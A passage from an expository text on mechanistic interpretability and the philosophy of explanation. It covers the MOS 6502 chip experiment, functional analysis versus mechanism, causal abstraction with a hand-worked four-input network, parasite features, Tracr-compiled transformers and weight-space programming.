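If the errors in the second formula are clearly smaller, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording set k to 20 and applied a version of this to the average activity of five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers, and the accumulator, which is the register that holds results of arithmetic. The method correctly showed the decoder affecting the status bits and the registers affecting the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly showed communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently,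 and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Even these mixed results benefited from knowledge of the design, because the experimenters already knew that the five regions were functional units. The correct results also don't show what signals pass between the regions or what each region does with them.

Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction to summarise all 3,510 transistors at once. They put the activity in a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looked for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, that make ‖X − WH‖² as small as possible. H contains six patterns of activity over time, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each transistor's activity. They chose six because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals from the design. One pattern closely followed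 the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the processor between reading memory and writing to it.

These signals are real parts of the design, so the method did find something, but the experimenters could recognise the patterns only because they already had the 25 signals to compare them with. Somebody who learned that the chip has a clock and a read-write signal would still not know that it adds numbers or how it does so.

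Their earlier algorithm used only the wiring. It sorted the transistors around three registers into groups with similar connections, and the groups made some sense. One contained transistors that store a value, others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. This is arguably the best result, since storing and inverting are subfunctions in the design. But the algorithm only sorted the transistors, and people who knew about chips described what each group did.

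### Whether the test was fair

One reply is that a video game was a poor choice of capacity to study. Starting a game exercises much of the processor in quick succession, so a failure could come from almost anywhere. Jonas and Kording accept this, and write that the ablations could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. With a program that only adds, for instance, a fault in the third one-bit adder would make sums wrong from the third or fourth digit on, and the experimenter could soon guess what the damaged part does. They used games because neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform one isolated operation. That is a fair reason in a paper about neuroscience, but it does not apply to neural networks, because a researcher can give a network only addition problems.

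Another reply is that single transistors are too small a unit. Most deletions of a single character from the text of Parnas' keyword index program would either stop it from running or, inside a comment, do nothing, and an experimenter would learn little from them about alphabetising. The standard account of the processor also mostly describes registers and adders rather than individual transistors. Jonas and Kording respond that disabling something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might separate functions roughly, but that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it. They are right, but the choice of unit still matters, because an experimenter who had disabled whole adders could at least have asked what they add.

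Engineers do work out the designs of unfamiliar chips. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says they might work out what each module does, then use the wiring to combine the modules into a hierarchical description. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Engineers also know what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, much as readers in Brooks' account search code for beacons.

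*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), which discusses the chip experiment, asks more generally whether examining the processor is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is, at least when the examination starts without a hypothesis about those processes. It does not show that chips or brains cannot be understood. Jonas and Kording blame "the approaches [neuroscientists] are currently taking".

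### Whether a functional analysis explains by itself

A person could know how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions without knowing which pieces of silicon do any of it. They would have a functional analysis but no account of its implementation. Philosophers disagree about whether such an analysis is an explanation or only part of one.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is only part of an explanation. On their view, a full explanation describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the behaviour. A functional analysis describes the activities and leaves out the parts, so it is a "mechanism sketch", which researchers complete by finding the parts. In his announcement of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology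 and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs Piccinini and Craver's reasoning: an activity needs something to perform it, so a description that mentions only activities omits something on which the behaviour depends. Piccinini and Craver also worry, as Cummins did with his two multiplying machines, that an analysis with no connection to parts might describe a way the system could work instead of the way it does.

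Defenders of functional analysis reply that it can answer a question completely without mentioning parts. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro uses a memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Rumana also discusses. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, asked whether a test number had been on it. If they searched their memory of the list and stopped at a match, they should have answered faster when the number was there. With six numbers, they would need 3.5 comparisons on average to find a match, but all six to rule one out. They took equally long in both cases, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains the equal times and seems to need no facts about neurons. Shapiro's *A tale of two explanatory styles in cognitive psychology* (2019) defends functional analysis as a distinct and legitimate form of explanation.

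Hardcastle's review of *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science* (2018) summarises a chapter in which Martin Roth and Cummins take a similar position. They start from regularities such as Fitts' law, which describes how people trade speed against accuracy in skilled movements. Psychologists treat the law as something to explain, and trying to explain it soon raises questions from several disciplines. Roth and Cummins think each question needs its own concepts and assumptions, so asking whether one discipline reduces to another is a poor way to understand the work. In the same volume, Frances Egan argues that details about neurons add nothing to an account of what a system computes and how this contributes to a capacity. Corey Maley and Piccinini defend the opposite view. Hardcastle suggests that they are mostly talking about scientific models, which may need every detail to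 be complete, whereas an explanation needs only what answers the question.

Rumana thinks both sides are partly right, depending on what is being explained. Sternberg asked why people took as long as they did, and not longer, when the number was absent. Few facts bear on that contrast, so an explanation of it can leave out the parts. General explanations can leave them out too, because many different physical systems may share one organisation. But an explanation of everything that made a difference to one particular event should include the parts. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver claim functional analyses are sketches but give reasons that concern what functional analyses should be.

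The mechanists seem right that an analysis must be true of the system at hand, and finding the parts is often the best way to check, though Sternberg's timings ruled out one kind of search without neuroscience. Calling a functional analysis a "sketch" can also mislead, because it suggests that the analysis comes first and that finding the parts is the hard work. Jonas and Kording had every part, with its exact position and connections, and their methods could not produce the analysis. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real brains. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood what each area contributes much better once they had hypotheses about the steps involved.

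### Neural networks as mechanisms

Some philosophers now apply the mechanistic view to trained neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. This involves decomposition, which divides a capacity into subfunctions, and localisation, which assigns each subfunction to a part of the system. It may also involve recomposition, in which researchers rebuild the system from what they have learned. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the same three steps. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

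Chris Olah and colleagues found units that seemed to detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. To see what made each unit respond, they generated images that activated it as strongly as possible. They then traced the connections back towards the input and found that early units detect edges, later units combine the edges into short lines, and still later units combine the lines into curves. To check whether the units were instead detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested them with artificial curves. The units responded whatever the curves' colour or filling. The researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same steps, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

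This work had much of what the chip experiments lacked. The researchers studied a narrow capacity, had a definite hypothesis about it, and chose inputs that could prove it wrong. Rebuilding the circuit was an especially demanding test, because the correlations and tuning curves from the chip would not have helped anyone build a processor. But the work covered only a small part of what InceptionV1 does.

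Unlike a chip, which has physical parts, a neural network is usually a set of numbers that ordinary computers multiply and add, so a strict mechanist might deny that it is a mechanism. Rabiza answers that analyses of networks are mechanism sketches in Piccinini and Craver's sense. They leave out the hardware, but it seldom matters to the questions researchers ask. The relevant parts are the units and weights, or larger patterns among them. Rabiza thinks a single unit is often too small to be a useful part, as a transistor was in the chip.

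Kästner and Crook consider the objection that biologists still do not understand the brain, so their methods may be a poor model for studying neural networks. They reply that networks are easier to study, because researchers know all the weights and the training data, can run any experiment on them with complete precision, and can choose to build networks that are easier to investigate. Part of this reply is less reassuring given that Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their chip and could run any experiment on it, but this was not enough for them to understand it.

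Some of the methods are also nearly the same. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the linear probe, a common tool for studying networks, is essentially equivalent to an established method for analysing brain scans. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to test whether they can read off a certain fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. As with the chip's read-write signal, success shows that the information is present, but not what the system does with it.

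Vilas and colleagues find a similar gap in research that relies on interventions. In many studies, researchers locate a component that affects a network's behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without saying what operation the component performs. One group located the layers that carry a fact in a language model, but altering those layers did not reliably change the fact. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely any method is to expose a wrong hypothesis, and testing it on systems whose design is already known.

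## When a network counts as implementing a program: a four-input example

Researchers can check whether a method recovers a network's program only if they agree on what it means for a network to have one. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a precise condition and illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. They chose the network's weights instead of training it.

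### The program and the network

The program takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it sets B₂ in the same way from A₃ and A₄. Then it sets its output, C, to 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 when both pairs match or both differ. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so B₁ and B₂ are 0 and C is 1.

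Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality. They use versions of it with shapes or faces to study abstract thought, because it involves noticing a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded so far. Some researchers argued that neural networks could never learn it in a way that carried over to new objects.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. Every unit after the inputs adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The weights form three tables, or matrices. Row i, column j of a matrix holds the weight from unit i of one layer to unit j of the next:

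```
     [  1  -1   0   0 ]        [  1  -1   1   0 ]        [  1    ]
W1 = [ -1   1   0   0 ]   W2 = [  1  -1   1   0 ]   W3 = [  1    ]
     [  0   0   1  -1 ]        [ -1   1   0   1 ]        [ -0.99 ]
     [  0   0  -1   1 ]        [ -1   1   0   1 ]        [ -0.99 ]
```

If x₁ to x₄ are the inputs, h₁ to h₄ the first hidden layer, k₁ to k₄ the second and y the output, these weights amount to:

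h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "agree" and anything above 0 means "disagree". The minus signs in the last matrix are necessary, though some copies may omit them. Without them, the network would output 1.98 on (1, 0, 1, 0) and wrongly report a disagreement.

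### What the condition requires

To compare the network with the program, a researcher first needs a mapping between them. The mapping gives each program variable its own set of units, with no unit in two sets, and a rule for turning the values of those units into a value of the variable. It may leave some units out. For this network, the mapping is:

| Program variable | Units | Rule |
|---|---|---|
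| A₁ to A₄ | x₁ to x₄ | The same value |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if h₁ = h₂, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if h₃ = h₄, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |

The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the program. The rule for B₁ works because h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the first two inputs match, and exactly one of them is positive when they differ.

Taken together, the rules translate a state of the whole network into a state of the program. Call this translation τ. They also translate an intervention i on the network, such as fixing h₁ and h₂ at certain values, into an intervention ω(i) on the program, such as fixing B₁. The program is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention that the mapping covers,

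τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(program with ω(i))

Here "Run" means the final values of all the variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the program.

An interchange intervention shows how this works. Take the input (1, 0, 1, 0) again, and replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they have on (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first two inputs match:

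| | Ordinary run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Final sum | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| Output | 0 (agree) | 0.01 (disagree) |
| Program | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |

The network gives the program's answer both times. The swap is a good test because the two pairs agree in both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so the network could not have produced "disagree" by repeating its answer to either input.

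This network is simple enough to cover every possible swap. Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. The output is then

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

When each input is 0 or 1, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q is defined the same way for the second pair. If p and q are equal, y is 0; otherwise, y is 0.01. A swap can only change which of these cases applies, and the program gives the right answer in all of them.

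The condition covers only values that the units take on some input. For example, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If someone set them both to 1 anyway, the rule would translate this as "the first pair matches", but the network would treat it as a large difference. If the second pair matched, the network would then output 0.02, or "disagree", while the program would output "agree". The mapping must therefore leave this case undefined.

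By Cummins' measures, the program alone explains a modest amount, because it breaks one comparison into three smaller ones. The weights add a different kind of explanation by showing how a few subtractions, with negative results discarded, can test for equality.

### The same answers from different variables

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second program that gives the same output as the first on all sixteen inputs. It has variables D₁ and D₂ in place of B₁ and B₂. It sets D₁ to 1 if the first two inputs are equal, as the first program does with B₁. But it computes D₂, the final answer, from all four inputs in a single step, then copies D₂ to C and never uses D₁.

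On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), D₁ is 0, while D₂ and C are 1. Changing D₁ to 1 leaves C at 1, whereas changing B₁ to 1 in the first program changes C to 0. The hand-built network behaves like the first program, so interventions can determine which program a network implements when outputs alone cannot. Interventions could not have distinguished Parnas' two designs for the keyword index if both had led to the same machine code.

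D₁ holds the information that the first pair differs, and a linear probe would find it there. But D₁ has no function, in Cummins' sense, in an analysis of how the second program gets its answer, because the program would give the same answer without D₁.

We can still find the first program inside the second if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. These definitions give the right values of B₁ and B₂ on every input. But to imitate setting B₁ to 1, a researcher has to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that only compares A₃ and A₄. On (1, 0, 1, 0), D₂ and C then become 0, as the first program requires. This seems more like writing the first program into the second than discovering it there. Whether it counts as implementing the first program depends on which redescriptions of a system we allow, and this matters much more for trained networks.

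### Whether the network executes the program

The hand-built network carries out both equality tests at once when it multiplies by W₁, rather than going through the program one instruction at a time. The zeros in W₁ keep the two pairs separate. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such a system counts as executing a program at all.

Martin Roth, who has also written with Cummins, argued that it can. In his dissertation, *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition*, and in a 2005 article, he examined a neural network that seemed to have cognitive capacities without executing a program, and concluded that it did execute one. In his view, the essential part of running a program is preserving its functional structure, including what would happen if a value were different. Roth disagreed with the general assumption among philosophers that only a sequence of causes in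 time could do this. He argued that the structure can take other forms, such as a geometrical one, and that neural networks can have it. For example, the zeros in W₁ organise the two tests without putting them in any order.

Gualtiero Piccinini's *Connectionist Computation* (2007) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: typical neural networks compute, computing requires executing a program, and these networks do not execute programs. Roth rejected the third claim, but Piccinini rejects the second. His *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, where a string is a sequence of symbols. This definition does not require a program. He later argued, in *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, that some networks compute in the same way as digital computers, which are themselves large networks of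 logic gates. Others compute differently, and some, perhaps including brains, do not compute at all.

Piccinini also has a stricter idea of what it is to execute a program. According to a passage quoted in *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010), a program in an ordinary computer both describes what the computer does and is a physical component whose function is to give the machine the capacity in question.

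The MOS 6502 chip contains examples of both cases. The processor executes the program for Donkey Kong, which is stored in memory as a list of instructions. But each of its one-bit adders adds digits because of how its transistors are connected, without following instructions. The four-input network is like the adder. A laptop that simulates the network does execute a program, but that program multiplies matrices and has no instruction for comparing pairs.

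Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "execute". Roth seems right if we use Cummins' loose sense of "programmed", and Piccinini is right that we shouldn't expect to find a stored list of instructions inside a network. But a program can explain a network without such a list, provided the network preserves the program's structure. Roth doesn't say exactly what preserving that structure involves, and constructive abstraction is one answer.

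### Trained networks and rotated variables

Trained networks rarely divide work among their units as neatly as the hand-built one. Despite the earlier doubts, networks have learned hierarchical equality and applied it to new objects. But when researchers looked inside one for separate sets of units that would serve as B₁ and B₂, they found none. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, each of which also carries part of something else.

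The researchers did find the program after a modest change of description, which was to rotate the space of activations. Suppose that a network stores two values, p and q, in two units as

u = 0.8p − 0.6q

v = 0.6p + 0.8q

Neither unit holds p or q by itself, but both are easy to recover, since p = 0.8u + 0.6v and q = 0.8v − 0.6u. To change p from 1 to 0 while q stays at 1, a researcher has to change u from 0.2 to −0.6 and v from 1.4 to 0.8. Changing either unit alone would change both p and q.

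*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, an automatic way to look for such rotations. The researchers pick a program and decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable should have. Training then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until swapping those coordinates changes the network's output as the program predicts. They score the result by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs that make the network give the program's answer.

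Geiger and colleagues build this into their condition. They hold that a system implements a program only if the program is a constructive abstraction of the system under some reversible redescription of its variables. As it stands, the condition allows both rotations and the much stranger redescription that turns the program with D₁ and D₂ into the program with B₁ and B₂.

### Any program in any network

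The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a similar problem, arguing that some simple accounts of implementation make it trivial. Suppose an object implements a program whenever someone can match its successive states to the program's. A rock passes through a series of physical states, so someone could label the first as the program's first state, the second as its second, and so on, and the rock would implement the program. David Chalmers replied that a program's state has several parts. The object must have a separate part for each, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. This requirement rules out the rock, and constructive abstraction is a more exact version of it.

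However, a recent theorem shows that the demand is still too weak if any mapping is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under certain conditions a network implements every program for the task it performs. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
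3. For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in enough layers, to give each variable of the program a place in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute from them the value of any variable in any program. If every output can be produced by some set of activations, the mapping can also turn the result of a swap into activations that produce whatever answer the program requires. Most of the program is then in the mapping rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as extreme overfitting, meaning that the mapping fits particular cases without capturing anything general.

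The theorem does not apply to the four-input network because the network loses information. The inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both produce (0, 0, 1, 0) in the first hidden layer. A program could store a copy of A₁ and compute the answer from the copy and the other three inputs. While this program runs on (0, 0, 0, 0), replacing the copy with the one from (1, 1, 1, 0) should change the answer to "disagree", and replacing it with the one from (0, 0, 1, 0) should leave the answer at "agree". The network does not implement this program, because its hidden layers are identical for those two source inputs and both swaps therefore give the same answer under any mapping.

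Larger networks seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all of it, if we ignore rounding in real computers.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The theorem shows that the mappings exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They trained a small network on hierarchical equality, using lists of four numbers as the objects to compare, until it was more than 99% accurate. Then they looked for three programs in it. One computes both equalities before comparing them, another computes only the first equality and does the rest in one step, and the last copies the first object before working out the answer.

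As the mapping for each program, they tried a direct assignment of units, a rotation, and a separate neural network whose calculation can be run backwards. Direct assignment generally worked worst. With rotations, the scores for the two equality programs fell substantially in the third layer. With the neural mapping, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so the drop may reflect the choice of mapping rather than where the network keeps its variables.

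The same kind of mapping also scored over 80% on a network whose weights were still random. The program that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every mapping, about as good as guessing. Sutter's team failed to learn the necessary mapping only for this program and had little trouble with the other two. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless say that the team could not learn the necessary mappings even with neural networks, and they take this as a sign of how contrived the mappings are.

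Sutter's team got similar results with Pythia language models on the task of naming the person who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The program checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Yet with neural mappings, the team found the program in models of all sizes, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. Training lowered the scores of the smallest models.

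An untrained language model has no ability to name the right person, so a functional analysis has nothing to explain here. The mapping learned to do the task, using the model's activations as input. This case also breaks the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept the permissive condition as a minimal account of implementation. They argue that a mapping which always makes a network respond as the program specifies gives a researcher complete control over the network, and that control is what matters on one popular view of causal explanation. They add that many true claims of implementation will not explain much. This use of "implement" is consistent, but a researcher who wants to know how the network gets its answers still has to separate what the network contributes from what the mapping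 contributes.

### Allowing only simple mappings

An obvious remedy is to forbid complicated mappings. A rotation, for example, cannot do much calculating of its own, and the network's later layers can easily use any information that a rotation can isolate. In Sutter's experiments on the 410-million-weight model, the rotations' scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer neural mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the rotations' scores reflected something in the model, although they were sometimes higher than the model's own scores on the task. The researchers say they share the intuition that mappings should be simple but cannot justify it formally.

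Restricting the search to rotations could also hide real structure. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that they stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. No rotation separates these "onion" representations into one coordinate per symbol. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large language model for a variable that affects the model's behaviour, but a researcher who searches only for rotations could miss one.

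*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even simple mappings can mislead. It describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The model has an extra unit that records whether the subject is male or female. This unit connects to nothing, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. Yet a simple mapping can make it seem as though the subject's gender decides whether the verb is plural.

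For example, suppose that the idle unit g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another value, n, makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Suppose also that the mapping's coordinates are g and n − g. For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so the coordinates are −1 and 0. If we replace the first coordinate with the +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep the second at 0, the mapping back to activations gives n = +1, and the model continues with "are". The swap copied the gender from a unit that does nothing into a value that controls the verb. The redescription of the program with D₁ and D₂ relied on a similar trick.

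The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and they found such features in real models without adding any units. In one experiment, they trained a mapping on the nonsensical rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Swaps in a Pythia model then followed the rule. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. Plain rotations had much weaker effects, although the researchers prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

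Another experiment looked at a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. There is a 1 to carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the ones digits add up to 11, but nothing to carry in 18 + 11 = 29. If a model stores the carry as a variable, swapping in its value from the second sum should make the model answer 81 to the first. With the slightly extended rotation, the researchers could reliably make such changes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

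They have two reasons to think that this carry was a parasite. First, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When they repeated the analysis for subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the directions lined up, and singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs. Second, removing the two coordinates from the addition model only lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Other parts might have made up for the loss, as in Cummins' example of the left kidney, so the removal is not conclusive by itself. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model does not normally use these coordinates to add.

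Researchers can avoid learning a mapping by fixing it in advance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network by replacing some of its parts and lets each remaining activation stand for itself, so the mapping cannot perform any of the computation attributed to the network. But the simplified model is still made of the network's own activations, so it may not contain variables that a person would recognise, such as "the first two are equal".

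### Asking what the activations represent

Another proposal is to count a mapping only if there is independent reason to think that the activations represent what the program's variables stand for. According to Geiger and colleagues, an internal state represents a property in a task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. B₂ meets all three requirements. It can be wrong because if the last two inputs match but someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ represents them as different, and the program gives a wrong answer.

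These requirements would exclude D₁ and the idle unit for gender, since both carry information that their systems never use. They help less in harder cases, because finding out what a network uses means intervening on it, and interventions require a mapping. To avoid circularity, one would need evidence of what the activations represent that does not depend on their role in the program. Some philosophers hope for a theory that would supply this evidence, but none is agreed on yet.

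Errors make it harder to say which program a network implements. A network might follow the four-input program except that it treats one pair of different objects as equal. We could say that it implements the program but misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly implements another program whose equality test includes this exception. The second description is more accurate, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may explain more if it is simpler, or if the wider system treats the network's answer for that pair as a mistake and corrects it.

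### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues emphasize prediction most. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do in situations they have not tried, and they can't learn that from a mapping that works only on the inputs used to find it. If a network really compares two pairs by testing each for equality, it should do so for arrows and currencies as well as for shapes.

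Some evidence suggests that this helps in practice. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the variables of a proposed program play their causal role on the new input, and another predicts from the values of those variables. Both predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than methods that ignored which features had a causal role.

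New inputs can also expose a bad mapping. When Sutter and colleagues trained a neural mapping on one set of names and tested it on others, it scored low. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way. The mappings in *Parasite Features* also passed tests on inputs held back from training, because those inputs were the same kinds of sentence or sum as the training inputs. And a mapping can predict well without helping us understand the network, as with Cummins' tide tables.

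Even the hand-built network's output does not always match its program when the inputs are numbers other than 0 and 1. On (5, 2, 3, 7), both pairs differ and the network correctly outputs 0. On (1, 0, 200, 0), both pairs also differ, but p is 1 and q is 200, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "disagree". By the formula for y, the network outputs "disagree" whenever the larger of the two differences is more than 199 times the smaller. With inputs of 0 and 1, this rule always gives the same answer as the program, so a researcher who tried only those inputs could not distinguish this rule from the program, however many swaps they made.

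## Networks whose weights were written from a program

Geiger and colleagues could choose the weights of their four-input network by hand because it is so small. For larger networks, researchers can have a compiler or a language model write the weights. Either way, the functional analysis exists before the network. Researchers can then check whether the network works as the analysis describes, and whether anyone could recover the analysis from the weights.

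### Compiling a program into a transformer

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. They wanted networks with a known design on which to test methods of explanation, much as Jonas and Kording had used a chip. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in a text. Some operations change each value separately, as a transformer's feed-forward networks do. Others move information between positions, as attention heads do, by selecting which positions each position reads and averaging the values there.

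Their main example works out, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the text "xacx", this gives:

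| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first builds a graph showing which operations depend on which, and lists the values each variable could take. It then translates the operations one at a time. The first line becomes a feed-forward network that works as a lookup table from tokens to 0 or 1, and the other two lines together become one attention head. Tracr assigns these pieces to layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on, gives every variable its own place in the lists of numbers that the layers share, and fills in the weights.

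The finished transformer holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one is is_x and one is frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing, because the design has to start with one even if the program doesn't need it. The next layer, a feed-forward layer, writes is_x. At position 4, the next attention head gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4 and writes frac_prevs as 1/4 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1/2. The last layer does nothing.

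This transformer meets the condition for implementing a program, and the mapping is of the simplest kind because one number represents only is_x. Changing is_x from 0 to 1 at position 2 makes the final answer 3/4, as it would in the program.

Tracr can also compile a program that sorts a list by counting, rather than by comparing and swapping items as a programmer might for the keyword index. For each number in the list, one attention head and a feed-forward layer count how many others are smaller. In the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. A second attention head then moves each number to the position given by its count, starting from 0. This suits a transformer because an attention head can compare every pair of positions at once.

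Lindner and colleagues write that their compiled models may not be realistic, though training could in principle find such weights. Because giving each variable its own place wastes space, they also tried compressing the models. They trained a single table of weights to compress the shared lists into fewer numbers and kept all the other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and stored the less important ones on top of one another, which is called superposition. Compression during training can therefore make even a network compiled from a program harder to read.

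### A network that plays Breakout

With Tracr, a person still has to write the program. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can work out a program and write the weights itself, which the paper calls weight-space programming. The model reasons about "what each part of a neural network computes, or should compute", and sets the weights accordingly. This reasoning is very close to functional analysis in Cummins' sense.

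One of their tests used a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The screen is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with six kinds of object, so the network has 600 inputs. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one for each action. Counting each unit's constant, that makes

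(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486 weights.

Astra wrote all the network's weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 points on average. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment in three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's three new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was remembering a network from its training data, they asked it for networks to play two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either. They also warn that the PPO result is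 probably weak, since other researchers have reported scores of about 679 with a carefully tuned PPO, though perhaps with different scoring. The experiment therefore shows that Astra can write a good network, but it doesn't show that writing the weights works better than training them.

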